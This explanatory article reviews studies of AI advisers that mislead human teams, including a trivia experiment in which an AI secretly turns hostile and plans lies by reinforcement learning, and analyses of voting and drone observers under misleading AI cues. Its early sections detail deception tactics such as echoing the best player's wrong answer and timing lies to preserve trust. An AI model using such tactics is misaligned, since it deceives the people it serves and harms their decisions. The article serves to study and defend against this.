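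Under the linear rule, a 60/40 split is hard to interpret. Ana might believe the odds are 60/40. She might be nearly sure of Hertfordshire but unwilling to risk scoring zero, or she might not want to give Chloe nothing. She might also be betting in proportion to the odds even though it lowers her expected score, which psychologists call probability matching. The confidence ratings could help separate these explanations, since they don't affect the score, although a rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't translate directly into a probability.

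Betting style also affects how much damage a hostile AI appears to do. Suppose everyone on two teams is 80% sure of the same wrong answer and 20% sure of the right one. A team that bets everything on its favourite scores nothing, while a team that splits its points 80/20 scores 60. The cautious team looks harder to manipulate, although the AI has fooled both equally. Manipulation can also leave the score unchanged, for example when an AI's lie lowers a player's belief in the right answer from 90% to 55% and the player bets everything on the most likely answer.

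### Ten fair rounds, then fifteen hostile ones

In the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. Average accuracy in those rounds, apparently the players' own, was about 42% in the researchers' breakdown, so a team had good reason to give the AI's answers a lot of weight. Under the log-odds rule for four options, and assuming independent errors, the AI's answer should get a weight of 2.20 and each player's a weight of 0.78. The AI's answer should therefore beat one shared by any two players but narrowly lose to one shared by all three.

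Teams would still have formed different impressions of the AI by chance. If each of its answers had an independent 75% chance of being right, it would get at most five of its first ten right about 8% of the time. About two of the 25 teams would therefore have entered the hostile phase after seeing the AI answer wrongly in at least half of the first ten rounds. The researchers used each team's average score in these ten rounds as a baseline and compared it with the team's score in the next fifteen.

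From round 11 on, the AI chose between a right answer and a wrong one in each round, after the players had answered alone. It knew their answers and the correct one. Few real attackers would know this much. An AI advising a hospital team, for instance, might know what each doctor thinks but would rarely be certain of the diagnosis.

When the AI lied, it gave the same answer as the player with the best record so far, provided that player was wrong. The log-odds rule shows why this is more damaging than a wrong answer that nobody else has given. Suppose Ana has been right 60% of the time, Ben and Chloe 45% each, and the AI 75%. On a question with four options, Ana picks a wrong answer, and Ben and Chloe both pick the right one. A player who weighed this evidence correctly and assumed everyone was honest would reach the following beliefs.

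| What the AI does | Belief in the right answer | Belief in Ana's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has not answered yet | 48% | 36% |
| Gives a wrong answer of its own | 29% | 22% |
| Repeats Ana's wrong answer | 12% | 83% |

The AI turns a close disagreement into near-certainty by repeating Ana's answer. A different wrong answer leaves the players split three ways, and some points may still go to Ben and Chloe. Repeating Ana's error may also make the AI look less suspicious afterwards, because the best player made the same mistake. The preprint doesn't specify which wrong answer the AI gave when the best player was right.

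This tactic also makes the points less informative, because the split between Ana and the AI reveals little when they give the same answer. Musaffar and colleagues partly solve this by tracking the total points placed on the AI's answer, whoever else chose it. But that total includes Ana's influence, so it doesn't measure how much of the error the AI caused.

### When a lie is worth its cost

A wrong answer from the AI lost the team points immediately but also made the players trust it less, so its later lies would do less harm. The AI therefore had to plan over several rounds. The researchers used model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system uses a model to predict the consequences of its possible actions and picks the one with the best expected total reward. Here, the model predicted how the players would allocate their points after each right or wrong answer. The AI also had to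 estimate how often the players would be right in later rounds. Because the number of rounds was fixed, it counted a point lost in the last round as much as one lost immediately.

In one version of the attack, the AI's reward for a round was the difference between the score the team would have had without the AI and its predicted score with it. To estimate the score without the AI, the researchers removed the AI's column from the predicted matrix and scaled up the remaining weights in each row to add to one. For a single player, their formula simplifies to

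damage = w × (h − a),

where w is the player's weight on the AI, h is the share of the player's other points that go to members with the right answer, and a is 1 if the AI tells the truth and 0 if it lies. If w is 0.30 and h is 0.60, a lie does 0.18 of damage, or 18 points, and a true answer does −0.12, which means that it helps the player by 12 points. The difference is 30 points, exactly the weight on the AI. However well the players are doing, lying instead of telling the truth therefore gains the AI whatever weight it currently has.

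A lie reduces the AI's influence in later rounds by an amount that depends on how quickly trust falls. In the Beta trust model from the experiments with honest AIs, with right and wrong answers counting equally, the AI starts with 35% of the weight if it has been right in 7 of 10 rounds and each player in 4. A true answer raises this to about 36% and a lie lowers it to 33%. If 45% of the players' other points would land on right answers, this difference is worth about 1.2 points per player in each later round, or at most 17 points over the remaining fourteen. The lie gains 35 points immediately. Under this model, an AI that plans to lie in every later round therefore has no reason to wait.

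Real players would probably notice an AI that was wrong every time. To make up for the model's weak performance, Musaffar and colleagues added a penalty to this version of the attack, based on the AI's ratio of right to wrong answers. The calculation above suggests they needed it because the model predicts that trust will fall too slowly for the AI to benefit from restraint.

To keep the planning manageable, the researchers also had the AI tell the truth whenever all three players were right and give a wrong answer whenever all three were wrong. Under the formula, lying is the better choice when everyone else is wrong, because a true answer would be the team's only source of points. Lying is also the better choice under the formula when everyone else is right, but a lone wrong answer to a question that all the players could answer would look very suspicious. Telling the truth in that case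 leaves the AI no worse off relative to a team without it, because h and a are both 1, and it improves the AI's record. If players are right 45% of the time and make independent errors, the AI would have a real choice in about 11 of the 15 hostile rounds.

### Predicting the players with psychology or with data

The researchers built two versions of the attack, each using a different model of the players. Twelve teams faced an AI that used the psychological model, which applies the Beta trust model to every team member. Thirteen faced an AI that used a small neural network, which had learned how players allocate points from an initial set of data, without any built-in theory of trust.

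| | Psychological model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Record it uses | every round so far | average over the last five rounds |
| Takes account of who is right on the current question | no | yes |
| How the researchers set it up | fitted after round 10 | trained on an initial set of data |
| How far ahead the AI planned | to the end of the game | five rounds |
| Extra penalty for too many wrong answers | yes | no |

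A researcher can see why the psychological model makes a prediction. If it predicts that Ana's weight on the AI will fall, the reason must be the AI's failures or her teammates' successes. The neural network outputs only the predicted matrix. The researchers thought it was too hard to interpret, so they didn't use it to estimate what a team would have scored without the AI, and had that version minimise the team's score instead. In the psychological model, the two goals should lead to the same choices, apart from the added penalty, because the score without the AI doesn't depend on anything the AI does.

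A five-round memory makes trust more changeable. One extra error lowers a five-round average by 20 percentage points, but the error drops out of the average five rounds later. An AI that expects players to behave this way has more reason to alternate lies with true answers than one that expects them to remember every round equally. Musaffar and colleagues chose the short window partly because people have limited working memory and partly to reduce computation. They found that the window's length made little difference to how accurately either model predicted the points, so the choice is not strong evidence that players forget earlier rounds.

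The neural network was also given information about who was right on the current question. The researchers use this as a rough stand-in for confidence, since players who know an answer are likely to argue for it and bet on themselves. Without this information, the psychological model would predict the same points for Ben whether he was certain or guessing. Some of the network's advantage may come from the extra information rather than from better modeling of how trust changes.

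The psychological model predicted the points poorly in the preprint, but the conference abstract by Musaffar and colleagues reports better results. The neural network still predicts best there, though the psychological model "does not lag too far behind". According to the unofficial summary of their paper, one of two changes in the new version is that the model predicts a fixed level of trust, whereas the preprint describes trust as a random draw from a Beta distribution. This could improve the predictions considerably. For an AI with 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, random draws would typically miss the average of 0.67 by about 0.13, so forecasts based on them would be noisy even if the average were exactly right.

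The revised model also changes how failures count. In the summary's formula, each right answer moves trust towards a ceiling of 1 by less than the one before, while every failure changes trust by the same amount. In the preprint's model, a failure matters less as the record grows. If the summary reproduces the formula correctly, a long run of good answers would protect the AI less in the revised model, and an AI planning with that model would have more reason to lie sparingly.

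The two attacks differ in too many ways to be a clean comparison of psychology-based and data-based prediction. If the network-based AI does more damage, the cause could be its better predictions, its shorter memory, its use of the current question or the absence of a penalty on wrong answers. To separate these causes, the researchers would need to give both models the same information and planning rules, and change only how they predict the players' points.

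## The trivia game with a secretly hostile AI: results and what they prove

Teams scored less after the AI turned hostile under both versions of the attack, but the drop was statistically significant only for the version that used the neural network. To measure the drop, Musaffar and colleagues used the average score from the ten fair rounds to project a cumulative score for the next fifteen. A team that averaged 165 points a round, for example, would have a projected score of 15 × 165 = 2,475 points for the hostile phase. The researchers plotted this projection as a straight line alongside the cumulative score that teams actually achieved, and also compared average scores per round.

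| Comparison | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network-based attack against fair rounds | 13 | lower score, p < 0.01 |
| Psychology-based attack against fair rounds | 12 | lower score, p = 0.12 |
| Network-based against psychology-based attack | 13 and 12 | lower score with the network, p < 0.05 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the attack had no effect. A value of 0.12 doesn't establish whether the psychology-based attack harmed the team. If the researchers used a two-sided test, the matching 95% confidence interval would run from a benefit about a quarter as large as the estimated harm to a harm more than twice as large as the estimate. Musaffar and colleagues still claim in their conference abstract that both versions "can effectively harm" the team. There is better evidence for a drop across the whole experiment, because the researchers found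 one with p < 0.01 when they later compared people with language models, apparently pooling all the human teams.

The preprint doesn't name the statistical test or specify whether it counts teams or rounds. Thirteen teams played 195 hostile rounds, but rounds from the same team share the same players, so a test that treated all 195 as independent would make the p-value too small.

A projection from ten rounds is also imprecise. If a team's score typically varies by 75 points from round to round, its ten-round average will be off by about 24 points, or about 356 points when projected over fifteen rounds. Averaging the projections of 13 teams reduces this error to about 100 points, which makes the average far more informative than any single team's projection.

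*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), a follow-up on the same 25 teams, counts attacks by the AI in 260 of the 375 hostile rounds, or 69%. If every wrong answer counts as an attack, the AI's accuracy in those 375 rounds was about 31%, down from 75%. The AI lied more towards the end, when it had fewer rounds left to use the players' trust.

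Some of these wrong answers were automatic, because the AI always answered wrongly when all three players did. If each player independently had a 45% chance of being right, all three would be wrong in about 17% of rounds, and the AI would have lied in roughly 70% of the rounds where it had a choice.

The follow-up doesn't break down the 260 attacks by version, so it can't show whether the psychology-based AI, which had an extra penalty for wrong answers, did less damage simply because it lied less often.

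### Where the points went

Musaffar and colleagues tracked how many points players placed on the answers chosen by the AI, by the team's best player and by its worst player.

| Points on the answer chosen by | Psychology-based attack | Network-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| the AI | weak fall | stronger fall (p < 0.001) |
| the best player | weak fall | weak rise |
| the worst player | weak rise | weak fall |

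The researchers conclude that teams quickly learned to distrust the AI but did not learn to trust their best player or distrust their worst. They offer two possible reasons why opinions of the AI changed faster. Players may have started with a high opinion of it because they had used systems such as ChatGPT, or they may have lost a lot of trust when it got an easy question wrong.

Research on individuals gives the second explanation some support. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023) found that people's trust in the AI and reliance on it fell especially sharply when an attack made it fail on tasks they felt sure about. In the trivia game, however, the hostile AI always gave the correct answer when all three players were right. Its most obvious mistakes, on questions everyone else got right, could therefore happen only in the fair rounds.

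A simpler explanation is that the AI's accuracy changed much more than the players' did. The AI's accuracy fell by more than half, while the players' average went from about 42% to 45% in the researchers' breakdown. Under the log-odds rule for four options, with players at 43%, the AI's ideal share of the weight would fall from about 47% to 11%. This is only a rough guide, since the hostile AI's errors depended on the players' errors, but players clearly had good reason to change their view of the AI, and they had much less reason to change their views of each other.

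A flat trend for the best player doesn't show that a team failed to recognise that player. The line would also be flat if the team gave Ana, its best player, the most points throughout. Comparing the gap in points between Ana and the worst player with the gap in the two players' accuracy would be better evidence.

Musaffar and colleagues also suggest that people may be slow to judge other people, or that the players' accuracies were too similar to tell apart. The second suggestion is plausible for a game this short. If Ana is right 50% of the time and Ben 35%, the chance that Ben has done at least as well as Ana is about one in three after ten rounds, and still about one in six after all 25.

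The researchers' most interesting suggestion is that the AI's lies may have discredited the best player. When the AI sided with that player's wrong answers, it may have reduced the player's influence and increased the worst player's. If so, the AI made the players worse at judging each other as well as at answering the questions.

A model that counts only right and wrong answers predicts that the AI's agreement with Ana's wrong answers won't reduce trust in her any further, because she would have been wrong on those questions whatever the AI answered. Trust in her could still fall further if players blame her more for errors that lose them more points. When the AI supports her wrong answer, they place more points on it, lose more, and may remember whose answer they backed. They might also suspect anyone who keeps agreeing with an AI they no longer trust.

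The way the researchers counted points could also produce the pattern without any damage to Ana's reputation. When the AI repeats Ana's wrong answer, the points on "the best player's answer" and "the AI's answer" are the same total. Suppose a player gives Ana 25 points and the AI 35 in an early hostile round, so their shared answer gets 60. If the player gives Ana 30 and the AI 20 in a later round, the total for the best player's answer falls to 50 even though Ana gets more points.

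The data could settle this, because they include the points each player gave to each member. Researchers could compare the points Ana received after making the same mistake as the AI with the points she received after making a mistake alone. A larger drop after shared mistakes would be evidence that the AI's lies also reduce the points human teammates receive. The trends in the preprint are weak and run in opposite directions under the two attacks, so they don't establish this.

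Players also gave the AI more points on harder questions. Musaffar and colleagues call this over-reliance and write that, as far as they know, they are the first to observe it in teams. But shifting points to the AI this way was mostly sensible in the fair rounds. Players were right on 55% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, so an AI with a fixed accuracy of 75% should have received about 36% of the weight on easy questions and 58% on hard ones. The follow-up describes the AI as less accurate on harder questions, which would narrow the difference between those weights if it also applied to the fair rounds.

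Players were most inclined to follow the AI on hard questions, and in the hostile rounds this habit hurt them. The AI always answered wrongly when all three players were wrong and correctly when all three were right. If players' errors were independent, the researchers' accuracy figures imply that all three would be wrong on about 29% of hard questions but only 3% of easy ones, and all three would be right on about 4% of hard questions but 31% of easy ones. The AI's rules therefore made it less reliable on hard questions.

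### How much of the loss came from manipulation

The teams' scores fell, but the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from manipulation. No team played the last fifteen rounds with the AI still honest, with no AI, or with an AI that made the same number of errors at random.

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparator matters. Suppose that players are right 43% of the time, which is close to the average in the researchers' breakdown, and that 43% of the points they place on one another go to members with the right answer. In the fair phase, the AI gets 40% of the points and is right 75% of the time. The team's score, as a share of the maximum, is

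0.60 × 0.43 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.558.

In the hostile phase, the AI gets an average of 30% of the points and is right 30% of the time:

0.70 × 0.43 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.391.

With a maximum of 300 points a round, the difference builds up as follows.

| Illustrative team | Share of maximum | Points per round | Points over fifteen rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays helpful | 0.558 | 167 | 2,511 |
| No AI | 0.430 | 129 | 1,935 |
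| AI turns hostile | 0.391 | 117 | 1,760 |

The team with the hostile AI scores about 750 points (30%) less than it was projected to score with the helpful one, but only about 175 points (9%) less than with no AI. The AI's wrong answers lose the team those 175 points, and the other 575 or so are lost because the team no longer gets the AI's help.

Suppose a team sees through the AI immediately and gives it no points from round 11 on. It earns 1,935 points, 23% below its projected score. A comparison with the fair rounds would count this loss as damage from the attack, even though the AI misled no one. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how gullible the teams were.

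The same problem affects the researchers' claim that people learn to distrust an unreliable AI too late, after it has done significant harm. In the example, a team whose AI has 40% of the points and 30% accuracy scores about 16 fewer points a round than it would with no AI. If players took five rounds to notice and then ignored the AI, they would lose 78 points, or 4% of what they would have earned without it.

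The psychology-based AI planned its lies by comparing against the score the team would have had without it, which is a better comparison than the one the researchers used to evaluate the lies. The researchers could also have estimated that score, by leaving the AI's points out of the real allocations. The estimate would be imperfect because players allocated their points after seeing the AI's answer. For example, Ben might have given Ana points only because the AI agreed with her.

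This indirect effect could be large. If the AI's lies draw points towards players who share its wrong answers, perhaps only 38% of the points placed on people go to members who are right, instead of 43%. The team's score would then be 0.70 × 0.38 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.356, or 17% below having no AI. The harm would nearly double, although the AI's own share of the points wouldn't change. One could estimate the indirect effect by starting from the average accuracy of the answers that players gave before they saw the AI's, which is the score that a team would get by splitting its points evenly among its human members.

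A random-error group would instead test whether it matters that the AI chose when to lie. In the example, an AI that was right 30% of the time at random and kept the same share of the points would also leave the team with a score of 0.391. Under this scoring rule, the team loses only the points that players place on a wrong answer. In a majority vote, a single lie can reverse the whole decision, so the timing of lies matters much more.

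Strategic lying can still do extra damage in the trivia game if it helps the AI keep more influence, if the AI lies when players are giving it more points than usual, or if its lies draw points towards players who are wrong. Suppose an AI that errs at random would keep only 20% of the points. The team would then score 0.80 × 0.43 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.404. By keeping 30%, the strategic AI lowers the team's score by a further 0.013 of the maximum, or about 60 points over fifteen rounds, which is a small part of the 750-point shortfall. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* compares carefully timed attacks with simpler strategies and finds that timing helps the attacker. However, that attacker wanted people to stop trusting the AI, whereas the hostile trivia player needed its teammates to keep trusting it.

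Because every team met the hostile AI in the same rounds, other changes over time, such as players getting tired or questions getting harder, could also have affected the scores. The breakdown by difficulty gives little sign of either, since the players' average accuracy rose slightly and the mix of questions barely changed. But the breakdown covers only fifteen teams' worth of rounds, and Musaffar and colleagues don't explain why it leaves out the rest.

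Learning could instead make the projection too low. Teams spent the first ten rounds working out whom to trust, so they might have scored higher in later rounds if the AI had stayed honest. The true loss compared with a helpful AI would then be larger than the reported one.

Tiredness can't easily explain why teams facing the network-based attack scored lower than teams facing the other attack, since both groups switched to a hostile AI in round 11. But the groups had only 12 and 13 teams, and the preprint doesn't describe how the researchers assigned them. If the researchers compared only scores from the hostile rounds, part of the gap could be due to teams that were weaker from the start. Comparing each team's change in score would be safer.

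The experiment does capture how players changed their reliance on the AI when they could see its record, which much research on attacks leaves out. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who make decisions with AI, criticises earlier evaluations for assuming that people decide independently of the AI's earlier predictions.

Real teams often can't do this because they rarely learn the right answer immediately. If the players in the example had no feedback and kept giving the AI 40% of the points, they would score 0.378, which is 12% below their score without an AI, rather than 9% below. The lack of feedback would also hurt the attacker, because both of its models need data on who was right. Musaffar and colleagues believe that such limitations make their attack largely ineffective in the real world. That seems fair for this attack, but an attacker facing a team without feedback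 might not need to plan so carefully, because its lies would not damage its record.

### Language models in the players' seats

Musaffar and colleagues also had four language models, released between July 2024 and January 2025, replay the games. For each round, the models received the members' records, the answers given by the players and the AI, and the players' chat, then divided 100 points among the four members. The models did not answer the trivia questions themselves because their training data probably included the answers. The replay was possible because the hostile AI chose when to lie based on the members' records of right and wrong answers, not on the points players gave it.

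The models scored about as well as the students. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better over the 25 rounds, while GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse. All four scored significantly lower in the hostile rounds (p < 0.05 for GPT-4o mini and p < 0.01 for the others), even though their instructions, unlike the students', warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

Seeing the chat noticeably helped GPT-4o mini in tests. Players' messages apparently contained useful clues that were missing from their records, perhaps about how sure they were. Giving the model the full history instead of the last three rounds made little difference. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards recent events, but older rounds may have added little useful information.

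The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through intermediate steps before answering, lost the most in the hostile rounds. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early mistake grows as the model reasons from it. They also acknowledge that these models' losses look larger mainly because they did better than the others when the AI was honest.

Even a player who always knew which members were right would have lost points in this replay, because no allocation can earn anything when all four members are wrong. If players are right 43% of the time and make independent errors, this happens in about 5% of fair rounds but about 19% of hostile rounds, because the hostile AI never gives the right answer when all the players are wrong. A player with that knowledge would therefore score about 15% less in the hostile phase, even without believing any of the AI's lies. A model that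 is better at recognising right answers can also lose more points when the AI stops supplying them.

The replay is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning makes a model easier to deceive. However, the more recent *Lying with Truths* (2026) tested 14 families of language models against groups of AI agents that colluded to create false beliefs, and it also found that reasoning models were easier to mislead.

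## Pooled decisions when one AI misleads everyone

In the trivia game, a team's score was the sum of three separate bets. Juries, hospital panels and committees instead combine their members' judgements into one decision. An AI that advises all the members can make that decision worse without making any member less accurate.

Voting works because people make different mistakes. If Ana gets a question wrong, Ben and Chloe can outvote her. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) lists two conditions for a majority vote to help: voters must be right more often than chance, and their errors should not be highly correlated. Advice from a shared AI can make voters' errors highly correlated even if they are still right more often than chance.

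### How a shared adviser weakens a majority vote

Suppose five people vote on a question with two options. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

Now all five consult the same AI, which is also right 60% of the time, and each copies its answer half the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right less often.

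| | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is right | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% |
| The majority is right | 94.2% | 16.3% |

Over many questions, the majority is right

0.60 × 0.942 + 0.40 × 0.163 = 0.630

of the time, five percentage points less than without the AI. A researcher who tested the members one at a time would find no harm at all.

The group gains only if the AI's accuracy, a, satisfies a × 0.942 + (1 − a) × 0.163 > 0.683, so the AI must be right more than about 67% of the time. An individual gains from any AI that is right more than 60% of the time. An AI with 64% accuracy would therefore make each member more accurate (62%) but the group less accurate (66.2%, down from 68.3%).

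The loss in accuracy grows with the size of the group. With 25 independent voters, the majority is right 84.6% of the time. If each voter instead copies the same AI half the time, and that AI is right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 60.7%. A large group that copies the AI this often is almost always right when the AI is right and wrong when the AI is wrong, so its accuracy approaches the AI's.

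*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows how to convert this kind of influence into a correlation between votes. If the AI and the voters are equally accurate, and each voter copies the AI with probability c, the correlation between any two votes is c², because the AI links two votes only when both voters copy it.

| Chance of copying the AI | Correlation between two votes | Majority of five is right |
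|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68.3% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 67.9% |
| 25% | 0.06 | 66.5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 63.0% |
| 100% | 1 | 60.0% |

Light reliance on a mediocre AI does almost no damage, because halving the influence cuts the correlation to a quarter.

Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the group is right, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. Without the AI, the five voters are unanimous 9% of the time, and 88% of their unanimous decisions are correct. When they copy the AI half the time, they are unanimous 26% of the time, but only 75% of their unanimous decisions are correct.

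Group members may not realise that they have consulted the same AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a forecasting paper, describes AI as a single source that many people consult privately. Ben might take Chloe's vote as independent support for his own without knowing that they both asked the same AI.

A hostile AI does more damage when people decide by majority vote than when they decide individually. If the AI in the example always lied, each member would be right 30% of the time, but the majority would be right only 16% of the time.

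### A formal analysis of panels that vote after AI advice

In *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for any number of people and options. In their model, each person first ranks the possible answers alone. The AI then reveals its ranking, and everyone revises at the same time, either copying the AI's top answer or keeping their own. The answer that most people rank first wins, and the AI has no vote.

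The result depends on three assumptions:

- People's first choices are independent, given what the right answer is.
- On average, people choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, by a margin of at least d.
- The chance of copying the AI, c, is the same for everyone and lower than d/(1 + d).

With two options, the third assumption means that each person must be right more than half the time even when the AI is wrong. Voters who are right 60% of the time on their own have a margin of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so c, the chance of copying the AI, must be below 0.20/1.20, or about 17%. At that limit, a person is right 0.83 × 0.60 = 50% of the time when the AI is wrong. If people copy the AI more often than this, larger groups are more likely to follow its mistakes. The 50% chance of copying in the worked example is far above the limit.

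For n people, m options and an AI with accuracy a, the chance that the right answer wins is at least

1 − (m − 1) × [a × exp(−½n·d²(1 − c)²) + (1 − a) × exp(−½n·(d(1 − c) − c)²)].

Karge and colleagues give an example with 50 people, three options, a margin of 0.30 and an AI that is right 20% of the time. If each person has a 10% chance of copying the AI, the formula guarantees that the right answer wins at least 15.9% of the time. With no AI, the guarantee is 78.9%.

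Both figures are worst-case limits, and the group will usually do much better. If people's wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong options, the right answer would win about 99% of the time without the AI and about 92% of the time with it. The formula gives almost no information about small groups. For the five independent voters, it guarantees a correct majority only 9.5% of the time, while the true figure is 68.3%.

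The formula also can't be used to identify when an AI helps. In the same example, an AI that is always right would lower the guarantee from 78.9% to 67.7%. Karge and colleagues warn about this and trace it to their proof, which allows for an AI that endorses every wrong answer along with the right one. The exact calculation for five voters is more useful because it gives the accuracy at which the AI starts to improve the group's decisions.

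### When AI advice makes errors less alike

Both calculations assume that people's errors are independent before the AI advises them. But people often make the same mistakes because some cases are hard for everyone. An AI that gets those cases right can make a group's errors less correlated.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, found this in an experiment with 336 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China. The trainees classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. An honest AI, which was right on 25 of the 30, helped one group during a training workshop, a second while they made their diagnoses, and a third at both stages. A fourth group had no AI help. The researchers then formed every possible three-person committee within each group and took majority votes from the members' diagnoses.

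| When the AI helped | Average trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI help, voting achieved about a third of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. With AI help during diagnosis, it achieved about three quarters. Help during training alone made trainees more accurate and somewhat reduced the errors they shared, but voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The researchers suggest that the training led everyone to approach the scans in a similar way.

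The trainees also followed the AI selectively. Those who had AI help only during diagnosis departed from its answer 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% when it was right. The copying model assumes that people follow the AI equally often in both cases, so it overstates the danger for groups that can spot the AI's errors. The damage from a shared AI therefore depends on whether people can still judge the case themselves, as the trainees could with the scan in front of them.

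### Drone observers with a misleading AI

Observers who have little time and can't see well are much more vulnerable to a misleading AI. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested such observers in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, a study funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They recruited 20 people and analysed data from 17.

Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset showing the view from a drone flying over a landscape. Objects came into view one at a time, and the participant had to decide whether each was a target. A marker over the object showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for a non-target. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong. They had about two and a half seconds to press a button, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Everyone saw 300 objects, half in daylight and half in dim light. Electrodes on the scalp recorded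 their brain activity throughout (an electroencephalogram, or EEG).

The participants responded individually and never worked as a team. The researchers then used a computer to form every possible team of two, four, six and eight people, including 24,310 teams of eight. For each object, the computer combined the members' responses in several ways. The main results come from the dim-light condition.

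| Decision rule, teams of eight | All objects | Objects on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Brain signals only | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Confidence and brain signals | 93.3% | 63.2% |
| Best individual, chosen in hindsight | 91.0% | 82.6% |

The 2025 paper doesn't give the AI's accuracy, but it gives enough other figures to calculate it. The majority vote was right 99.0% of the time when the AI was right, 42.6% when it was wrong and 89.4% overall, so the AI must have been right about 83% of the time. That means it got only about 25 of the 150 objects that each person saw in dim light wrong.

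The experiment by Baker and colleagues shows how a group copes when a fallible AI is wrong. They call the wrong cues deceptive, but they don't describe an AI that chose when to lie, as the hostile trivia player did.

The copying model fits the results quite well. In that model, the gap between people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong equals the chance that they copy it. In the paper's figures, this gap is 45 to 48 percentage points, close to the 50% in the worked example. The figures also imply that participants would have been right about 85% of the time without the AI. The researchers ran no trials without the AI, so the experiment didn't directly measure how much the misleading cues lowered accuracy.

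Most of the drop in accuracy happened before the votes were pooled. The average individual was right on 43.5% of the misleading objects. Voting didn't correct people's errors, but it lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. If each person had independently been right 43.5% of the time, an eight-person majority would have been right only 36% of the time.

Participants also differed widely in how easily the AI misled them. The best member of an eight-person team was typically right on 82.6% of the misleading objects. If everyone had been equally susceptible, the best of eight would have reached about 58% by luck alone. A majority vote gave the people who resisted the AI better no extra influence.

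### Why confidence weighting can fail

Under ordinary conditions, giving confident people more influence often helps a group decide well, because people who know the answer tend to be surer of it. But a shared AI changes people's confidence as well as their answers, so the extra influence may not go to those who resisted its advice.

Five hypothetical observers look at a target. Before they see the AI's cue, two correctly identify it, each with a confidence of 80, and three get it wrong, each with a confidence of 40. Weighted by confidence, the correct answer wins by 160 to 120. The AI then wrongly marks the object as a non-target. This reassures the three mistaken observers, whose confidence rises to 60, and makes the other two doubt themselves, so their confidence drops to 60. The wrong answer now wins by 180 to 120, although nobody has changed their vote.

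The drone results were less extreme. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly about 31% of the time at very low confidence, 40% at medium confidence and 58% at very high confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was weak (r = 0.158) but still positive, and weighting by confidence raised team accuracy on misleading objects from 42.6% to 54.4%. Baker and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it a "Metacognitive Collapse", meaning that people had lost the ability to judge their own accuracy.

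Confidence weighting didn't help more because its weights are never negative. On a misleading object, people with medium confidence were wrong more often than right, so the ideal log-odds rule would count their votes against the answers they chose. Confidence weighting still counts those votes in favour, though less strongly than very confident votes. A team can't easily correct this, because it doesn't know which cues are misleading, and on other objects a positive weight may well be right for a medium-confidence vote.

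### Using brain signals instead of votes

Baker and colleagues propose basing the team's decision on people's brain activity instead of their button presses and confidence ratings. They suggest that the visual parts of the brain may register an object correctly even when the person follows the AI's cue. For each participant, they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on EEG recordings from around the moment the marker appeared. They then combined the classifiers' outputs into a team decision, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

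The method using brain signals alone was right on 68.3% of the misleading objects, compared with 54.4% for confidence weighting. The researchers had predicted that it would also beat the best individual, but it did not. Adding confidence ratings to the brain signals lowered accuracy on misleading objects to 63.2% but gave the best overall accuracy. Overall accuracy matters more for choosing a method, since the team can't know in advance when the AI will be wrong. Brain signals alone beat confidence weighting by only 0.3 percentage points overall.

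There are good reasons to be cautious about the 68.3%. According to the 2025 paper's methods section, the researchers applied each participant's final classifier to all of that participant's trials. These would include the trials it was trained on, which could inflate its accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about the electrodes. One passage names those over frontal and motor areas as the most useful, but a table lists mostly electrodes towards the back of the head.

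The AI's errors also affected the brain signals. If the AI was right 83% of the time, the brain-signal method's overall accuracy implies that it was right on about 96% of objects when the AI's cue was correct. Its accuracy therefore fell by nearly 30 percentage points when the cue was wrong, about half the drop for the majority vote.

When time allows, collecting people's votes before they see the AI's answer is a much easier way to get judgements the AI hasn't influenced. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

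The five-person example shows why. Suppose the five people vote first, and the group then adopts the AI's answer unless at least four voted against it.

| AI's accuracy | People vote after seeing the AI's answer | People vote first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| 60% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| 0% (always lies) | 16.3% | 33.7% |

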